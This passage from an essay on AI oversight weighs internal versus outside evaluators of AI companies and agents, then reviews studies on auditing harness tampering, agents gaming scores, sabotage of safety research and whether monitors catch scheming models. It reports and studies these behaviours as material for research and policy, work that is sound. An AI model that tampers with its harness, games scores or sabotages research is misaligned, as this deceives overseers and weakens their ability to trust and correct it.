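A company can also withdraw its promise to stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The stopping rule helps explain this choice. If a rival would soon build an equally dangerous model, one company's pause prevents a smaller fraction of the loss, so s falls and the threshold rises. The pause also costs more if customers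 move to the rival. But the company that would bear the cost of pausing also decides whether this argument justifies continuing.

Competition can influence such judgments even when a company believes it is being careful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic may have been right, but an outsider could not tell from its decision to continue, because a company with weaker safeguards would have had the same commercial reasons to continue and make the same claim.

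These cases support leaving the emergency halt with people close to the system, who can act within minutes. They give less support to letting the same people define failure and decide when to restart. Those decisions can usually take longer, so there is time to involve someone who loses nothing from the delay.

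## When the referee should belong to another organisation

Most people inside an AI company gain from a release through their shares, bonuses or standing with colleagues, so they lose something when it is delayed. An outside referee has no release to protect but may still depend on the company for money, access or permission to publish.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, treats these dependencies separately. It covers verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the system does what its users need. It distinguishes three ways in which the checkers can be independent of the developers:

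- Technical independence means that the checkers didn't help to build the system and form their own understanding of the problem it should solve.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without first needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that a separate organisation controls the budget, so the developers can't cut a review short by withdrawing money.

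An annex to the standard grades five forms of review by these criteria.

| Form of review | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Classical review is for systems whose failure could kill people or cause very large losses. In a modified review, the checkers report to the main contractor managing the whole project. Integrated reviewers work beside the developers and comment on unfinished work, so the developers hear about faults sooner, but the reviewers may adopt the developers' assumptions. Internal review uses the developer's own staff, preferably people who didn't work on the system. Embedded reviewers, the least independent, belong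 to the development organisation and work alongside its developers.

AI companies now use "embedded" differently. Their embedded evaluators work in the company's offices but have another employer, so they most closely match the standard's integrated form.

The bug-fixing agent's possible referees fit the scale roughly as follows.

| Referee | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Closest form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
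| Separate process run by the agent's team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Embedded |
| Internal safety team | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Internal |
| Contractor paid by the company | Rigorous | Depends on the contract | Conditional at best | Between modified and internal |
| Non-profit with its own funding | Rigorous | Conditional, since the company grants access | Rigorous | Modified |

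The standard grades the people who do the checking, so a separate process gets the same grade as the team that runs it, no matter how secure the server is.

A non-profit with independent funding can still depend on the companies it judges. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on system safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A rule against all such ties might leave very few qualified referees.

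### The case for an internal referee

An internal team knows which part of the harness changed last week, who changed it and which old tests no longer distinguish good versions from bad ones. It can also watch training as it happens and stop a run within hours, as one did at OpenAI in September. An outsider has to learn much of this first, often in very little time. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days before the model's release and received four. NPR notes that under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had.

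A company could solve that problem by inviting evaluators earlier. Leaks are harder to prevent. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff might take proprietary information to rivals. The companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but the first might inhibit the evaluators, and the second would reduce the already small number of evaluators available.

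An internal referee is often the better choice for finding faults quickly, but this advantage matters less when the company already knows about a fault and has to decide whether to act on it or tell anyone.

### The case for an outside referee

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that governance, like refereeing or licensing, requires a judge separate from the party under judgment. In his view, a football team that officiates at its own match isn't refereeing at all. Sawaf accepts that serious oversight needs an inside view of the system, which only the developer currently has. He therefore proposes a judging layer outside the system but connected to it while it runs, and points to bank supervision and drug approval as fields where outsiders already have such access.

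Much of this argument is about what should count as governance. An internal team that stops a bad release has prevented the harm whatever we call it, and OpenAI did shelve a model because of its internal tests. Sawaf also counts a system as governance only if it works against every threat, from a misleading answer to an agent acting without permission. This all-or-nothing standard doesn't help a team decide how much separation a particular agent needs.

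The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

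Anthropic's staff had therefore seen the problem, and the outsiders contributed by telling the public how close the estimate was to the line. They also judged the same evidence differently from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

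### What happens when the audited company pays

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how payment affects auditors in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to commission regular pollution audits, and normally each chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers rechecked some of these auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

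Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The rechecks put the true share at 59%. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. In response, the plants reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how likely they were to be caught all at once, so it doesn't show how much payment alone matters. A change in the American bond market isolates payment better. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings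 rose and the difference disappeared.

More reassuring evidence comes from Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam, who studied American companies in financial distress. They found no link between the consulting fees auditors earned from a client and the auditors' willingness to warn that the client might fail. They suggested that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation kept the auditors honest.

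These results fit together if an auditor weighs two possible losses. Let V be the value of keeping a client and q the added chance of losing it after an honest but unfavourable report. Let R be the loss if a false favourable report comes to light, and d the chance that it does. An auditor who cares only about these losses will report honestly if

dR > qV.

Suppose a client is worth $1 million and an honest report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing it. Honesty then costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of coming to light, R must exceed $6 million to outweigh that loss. Random assignment in Gujarat brought q close to zero because a plant couldn't drop its auditor. The rechecks raised d. Lawsuits raise R, but probably not by much for AI evaluators, because courts have few agreed standards for deciding whether an evaluation was negligent.

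The inequality also applies to unpaid referees, because V can be the value of future access. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research told readers of their Hugging Face investigation that their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were shaped by a concern not to discourage AI companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. They changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

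### Embedded evaluators arrive

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay's main commitment, under which every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

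Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges objects that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it granted. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the largest AI companies employ thousands.

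Anthropic's first named partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test models, assess whether they behave as intended and try to break their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's part directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

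The two companies had already formed a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. V in the inequality therefore includes a large commercial partnership as well as the evaluation fees. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

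In September, evaluators published an open letter asking, at a minimum, for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports a further condition, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet this condition. Anthropic chose it partly because it knows how businesses use AI, but Accenture could supply that knowledge as an adviser and leave the verdict to someone else.

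### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. One of these sources indicated that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

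Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For firms new to the work, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI replied that it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. It normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

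If a report needs a company's approval, the company can suppress an unfavourable conclusion, which IEEE 1012's managerial independence is meant to prevent. A company that can only redact facts can't do this, but it may remove the facts that support the conclusion.

METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026 shows how much redaction can remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and read internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. One set of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing those scores gave estimates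 from 1.1 to 2.9.

With a range this wide, a reader would want to see the evidence that persuaded METR to settle near 2. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

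Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. Cotra (2026) had warned against this some weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so it is too early to speak of "auditing" as if evaluators were checking accounts against known rules. She also argues that safety standards can't develop if they rest on opaque judgment. If she is right,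 an outside referee's independence is less valuable when nobody else can examine the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could provide some of the scrutiny that publication would have allowed, but this would cost more and increase the risk of leaks.

### The terms agreed in October and November

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with access like an employee's, separately from the study of research speed. The team's six members have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. They work apart from the rest of METR, and according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic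 on other projects can't see the team's work.

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

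OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It may set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
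|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence |
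| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks by individual employees, but it also gives the company influence over the kind of evidence interviews are most useful for, such as accounts of decisions that nobody wrote down.

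Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of continuing access like an employee's. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, selected for each assessment, and Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman pledged, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

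On the IEEE scale, METR at Anthropic is close to integrated review, though the redactions take away some of its managerial independence. Faculty is less independent than METR both managerially and financially, because as a newcomer it will probably need approval for its reports, and Anthropic pays it. Neither METR's nor Faculty's published role includes the power to halt a training run.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

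OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. A spokesperson told CNBC they had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

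Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by speaking to an evaluator. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the employees shared and what the policy allowed. Even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly, other staff may now tell evaluators less, and an embedded evaluator depends on staff to point out what the documents omit.

A written agreement can reduce this fear by listing what employees may discuss and protecting those who keep to the list. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The bug-fixing agent's company could adopt a similar rule and name the few subjects that need permission, so engineers don't have to guess.

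### What the rules let an outsider do

Under most current rules, an outside referee can examine and report but can't stop anything. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, commits them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Reuters notes that the accord doesn't specify how such reviews should work, so an evaluator has only the powers its contract with the company gives it.

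California has gone further in defining who counts as an auditor. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In the model proposed by Fathom, a policy non-profit, the government licenses these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight the organisations might begin "rubber-stamping" to keep their customers. A licence gives their verdicts some standing, but testing a model doesn't include the power to block its release.

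According to The Decoder, Illinois' SB 315 belongs with the transparency bills that Anthropic has backed. Such bills help outsiders find out what a company is doing. In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted qualified third parties to test models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could increase those risks. He also wanted a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model. In his proposal too, the testers would report their findings and the agency would decide whether to act on them.

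The European Union's rules for general-purpose models come closest to this division. The AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, NPR reports. But the Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts only report their findings, while the Commission can demand that the company reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine the company if it refuses.

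There are good reasons to keep the referee's role separate from the power to halt training. A small non-profit with that power over a billion-dollar training run would face enormous pressure and perhaps lawsuits. But if no public body can act on the report, the outside referee has no authority to enforce a failing verdict.

### Choosing for the bug-fixing agent

The rule for halts can be adapted to outside review. Let p be the probability that a new harness contains a serious fault, u the share of such faults that only the outsider would catch, L the loss from one fault and C the cost of the review, including delay. Reviewing a version is worthwhile if

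puL > C.

Suppose p is 1%, u is 30% and C is $20,000. A review then pays for itself only if a serious fault would cost more than about $6.7 million. u matters as much as the cost of a fault. An outside organisation that reruns the internal team's tests will have a u close to zero, even if it is financially independent.

The table applies these illustrative figures to three uses of the agent.

| Stakes | Suitable referee | Delay | Cost of outside review | Knowledge of the system | Conflict of interest |
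|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: patches stay in a test repository, L = $1,000 | The team's own scoring server | Minutes | None | High | The team wants approval, but a bad patch does little harm |
| Medium: patches reach customers in stages, L = $1 million | A separate internal group, with an outside review each quarter | Hours for the internal check | $20,000 a quarter | High inside, partial outside | The internal group shares the company's wish to ship, and the outsider wants its contract renewed |
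| High: patches go straight into hospital systems, L = $100 million | An outside body that must approve each version | One to four weeks | $20,000 a version | Limited at first, better if the outsiders are embedded | The outsider may fear losing access or future work |

At medium stakes, the expected benefit of reviewing one version is $3,000, well below the cost. But if the agent adopts ten versions in a quarter, one review of all of them could prevent up to $30,000 in losses. Some of those losses will already have happened by then, so the review breaks even only if it comes in time to prevent two-thirds of them. The review would be more useful if the outsider also examined how the internal group reached its verdicts, because correcting that process would improve the checks on later versions.

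When the stakes are high, the benefit is $300,000 a version, which justifies the cost and a wait of several weeks. The internal team should keep its power to stop the agent in an emergency. The hospitals could pay into a common fund and choose the referee for a fixed term, so that the company can't replace it after an unfavourable verdict. The contract should let the referee publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

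## Testing the referee and ending the regress

The hospitals' referee could have its own funding, a fixed term and the right to publish, and still approve bad harnesses because it doesn't recognise them. Its contract doesn't show how often this happens, so someone has to test the referee on cases whose answers are already known.

### Planting known faults

Software engineers have long tested their tests by planting bugs in a program and counting how many the tests catch. They can test a referee the same way. For the bug-fixing agent, an engineer could take a real harness change and add an edit that drops timed-out repair tasks from the success rate. In the same place in a second copy of the change, the engineer would add a harmless edit that lists timed-out tasks separately but still counts them as failures. The referee would judge both copies without being told that either is a test, and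 the release server would never install them.

A referee that flags everything catches every fault, so the test also needs the harmless edits to expose false alarms. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) therefore scores a verifier by its detection rate on faulty cases minus its false-alarm rate on matched clean ones. A verifier that flags cases at random scores about zero, however many it flags. The test set has 637 pairs of faulty and clean cases, with faults that range from fabricated claims to exploiting a badly specified task.

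*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a synthetic test with 100 bundles of company documents that each contained one planted error and 20 bundles that contained none. The monitors' results for the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. Without the clean bundles, someone might have mistaken the monitors' alarms on the faulty ones for detection.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the referee's detection rate. If the referee catches 42 of 50 planted faults, the estimate is 84%, with a standard error of about 5 points. Even if it catches all 50, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6%.

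### Auditors tested on harness tampering

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tested AI auditors on harness changes with planted faults. In their opening example, two lines in a mostly harmless change overwrite the agent's accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it.

They classify each case by where it occurs and what it breaks. It can occur when the harness runs a version, evaluates it, selects it, records the result or passes material on to later rounds. The edit may break any of seven obligations:

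- a measurement must support the claim based on it;
- a record must match what happened;
- a computation or decision must follow its procedure;
- actions must stay within permitted access;
- protected files and data must stay intact;
- each result must have the right source;
- nothing required may be missing.

The overwritten accuracy is a recording failure because the saved value doesn't match the result. The classification doesn't depend on intent, so an accidental bug can count as tampering.

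Wang and colleagues took recorded changes from three systems. AFlow searches for better workflows, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of coding agents that modify themselves, and HyperAgents also lets agents modify their improvement procedure. GPT 5.6 Sol added one to five pairs of edits to each change. The two edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Since the same model wrote both, an auditor couldn't pick out the bad edit by its style. People checked a sample for quality.

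The auditors had two tasks, each with about 1,800 samples. In one, they judged a marked piece of code. In the other, they had to find the tampering in the whole change without any marks.

| Auditor | Correct on marked code | Planted faults located | Harmless edits flagged | Difference, in points | Cost of the search task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | 77.4 | $244 |
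| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | 74.8 | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | 72.8 | $93 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | 68.6 | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | 56.6 | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | 51.3 | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | 24.6 | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | 13.0 | $4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | 2.2 | $4 |

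The trained Qwen model would rank third by detection rate alone, but it also flagged 81% of the harmless edits, so its flags gave almost no information about whether an edit was harmless.

Most auditors did worse when they had to find the fault themselves, and explaining it was harder still. In the search task, Claude Opus 5 named the right stage for 53% of the planted faults and the right obligation for 55%, counting missed faults as wrong. An engineer who receives its alarm may still have to work out what the problem is.

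GPT 5.6 Sol located the most faults, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote them. Any advantage was probably small, since Claude Opus 5, which comes from another company, did almost as well.

### What an auditor found in released runs

Wang and colleagues then audited materials that the developers of five systems had released. They used GPT 5.6 Luna, which cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 5 on the search task. The five systems were the three above, ADAS, which designs new agents in code, and ScientistOne, a research system whose agents edit shared workspaces but don't evolve their own harness.

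| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown, because the released files don't record its ancestry |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These findings of tampering come from one model, Luna, and are unconfirmed. Nobody had established which of the released changes were bad, and Wang and colleagues checked only a sample of Luna's predictions by hand. In the earlier test, Luna missed a quarter of the planted faults and flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. One iteration can contain many edits, and each could cause a false alarm. If every iteration had three harmless edits and Luna judged them independently, it would flag at least one edit in 17.7% of iterations,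 nearly AFlow's whole share. False alarms alone are less likely to explain ADAS's 84.6%, which would require about 29 harmless edits per iteration.

The findings often persisted. Wang and colleagues identified the best agent at each iteration, using the system's own selection rule, and counted the findings in its ancestry. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Runs of 20 iterations or fewer accumulated little, and several of AFlow's final agents had no findings. An early false alarm would also persist in this count. Still, the result is a reason to check early changes carefully, because selecting the highest-scoring agent didn't remove them.

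Of Luna's findings in HyperAgents, 59% concerned evaluation, while in ADAS the largest group, 42%, concerned how the harness ran its agents. An auditor that checked only the scoring code would have missed many of these findings.

### How often an alarm is right

Let π be the share of changes that contain tampering, r the auditor's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

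Suppose Claude Opus 5's detection rate of 84.2% and false-alarm rate of 9.4% held for whole changes. If 2% of 1,000 changes contained tampering, the auditor would flag about 17 of the 20 bad changes and 92 of the 980 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. If 10% contained tampering, about half would be correct.

A rate near 2% is plausible for some systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise ways to train faults such as deception out of smaller models. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the flagged cases and may have shared the agents' blind spots.

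The best auditor depends on which mistake does more harm. At a tampering rate of 2%, about 72% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's alarms would be right, but it would miss three-quarters of the bad changes. When later versions inherit the harness, misses are usually worse than false alarms. Even with Claude Opus 5's rates, the chance that at least one bad change gets through in 80 rounds is about 22%. As with halts, the bug-fixing team should tolerate many false alarms.

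These rates may not apply to a skilled saboteur. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had an expert carry out ten research projects honestly and then sabotage new attempts at the same questions. The expert could alter the experiment's design or its presentation as well as its code. Human auditors with the full records, AI assistance and 90 minutes of working time rated a random sabotaged project as more suspicious than a random honest one 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The best AI auditors reached about 74%. All the sabotage came from one person, who already knew the honest results, so a real saboteur might find the task harder. But the gap between these results and those of Wang and colleagues suggests a referee can do well on planted edits and still miss faults that someone has worked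 to hide.

### Who checks the referee

Someone must decide that the planted faults are faults, and that person can be wrong too, so every referee seems to need another. Hurwicz (2007) discusses the Roman poet Juvenal's version of this objection in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* If guardians need guardians, so do those guardians, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Hurwicz nevertheless observed that many rules are fairly well enforced in practice.

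One reason is that each level can have less to check than the one below. The bug-fixing agent's referee might judge hundreds of changes a month, while an engineer tests the referee with 50 planted faults. Someone from the hospitals could then run 10 of those faults to confirm that they do what the engineer claims. That person can still make mistakes, but the job is small enough to do thoroughly. There are four common proposals for where such a chain could end.

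The chain could end with a check that is much easier than the work it checks, such as Freivalds' test for matrix products. Hurwicz's physical example is spikes at a car park's exit, which slash the tyres of anyone leaving the wrong way and need no honest guard. But most repairs have no such check. Splitting a difficult judgement into smaller ones doesn't always help either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment is to a model's behaviour elsewhere.

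Evidence from the world can also settle a dispute. If a repaired program crashes again, two referees who approved the repair were both wrong. This works when mistakes appear soon and people can correct them, but fails when the first clear evidence is a disaster. Outside tests can also be corrupted, as when the benchmark was poisoned in the Hyperagents experiment that Pu and colleagues describe.

Several referees with different faults can catch what the others miss. When Shenoy and colleagues took the better of two human diagnoses for each act of sabotage, the average score rose from 22% to 34%, with half credit for partial answers. Using every human audit raised it to 47%. But these figures assume that someone can tell the right diagnosis from the wrong ones. Nearly half of the acts of sabotage escaped every human auditor. Referees whose errors are correlated will also add less.

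The chain could instead end with people who are answerable for the result. Hurwicz relied partly on "intervenors", his word for people with the integrity and influence to restrain dishonest officials. He thought elections could help even where no such people exist. But voters, courts and customers can punish only the failures they discover. A conscientious person may also have too much to read. Inc. Russia reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents doing the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays each day. The figure comes from a November 2026 letter from the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute to the prime minister.

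The bug-fixing team can combine all four, because each fails in different circumstances. A small program can check whether old crashes return, customers' reports can reveal faults that the tests missed, and a named engineer can be accountable for the approvals. Combining them is harder when it isn't safe to wait for real-world evidence.

### Whether AI should judge alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. This includes judging whether the next model is safe to use, and researchers disagree about how much of that judgement AI can take over.

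Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that an AI system could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Training an AI system on human approval tends to leave the errors that people don't notice. The system may also make mistakes that no human would, and produce more work than reviewers can read carefully.

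Combining the results can also make people overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose the odds of scheming start out even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers would look just as reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, even if nobody made a mistake in any single paper. In most sciences, later results would expose the overconfidence, but here people might release a dangerous model first.

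A commenter on the LessWrong post *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, whereas people can assess alignment only with their own fallible judgement.

Those who favour automation worry mostly about time. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that safety work probably won't keep up if it still depends on slow, scarce humans while AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI. He would start by automating research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use it to improve methods for judging the rest. People could keep supervising throughout. He admits that this could fail, especially if the AI systems are scheming, and he also wants developers to slow down.

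Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who puts the case more bluntly: if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options". Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He hopes first to build a model that matches human alignment researchers and that they trust more than themselves to do the work. In its letter, the AI Security Institute also expects companies to hand checking to other AI systems if AI produces more code and experiments than people can review. It warns that errors missed at that stage could affect later models, but acknowledges that the pace of progress is uncertain.

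Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for automation. Their agents' best methods reduced all ten faults studied and worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The agents did better than experienced researchers on the seven faults for which the researchers had proposed methods, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks already measure, partly because they consider such work comparatively safe to automate. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise.

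The dispute is therefore mainly about whether success on measurable problems will carry over to problems that can't be measured. Transformer asked alignment researchers whether any standard test shows that an AI system is ready to do alignment research, and they knew of none. The sabotage study is the closest thing to such a test in the evidence here. The best AI auditor fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage and the human auditors 17%, though the study was too small to be sure that the AI was better. These results give little reason to prefer an unaided human referee, but even the best AI auditor failed to fully identify most of the acts.

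### Signs that a referee has stopped working

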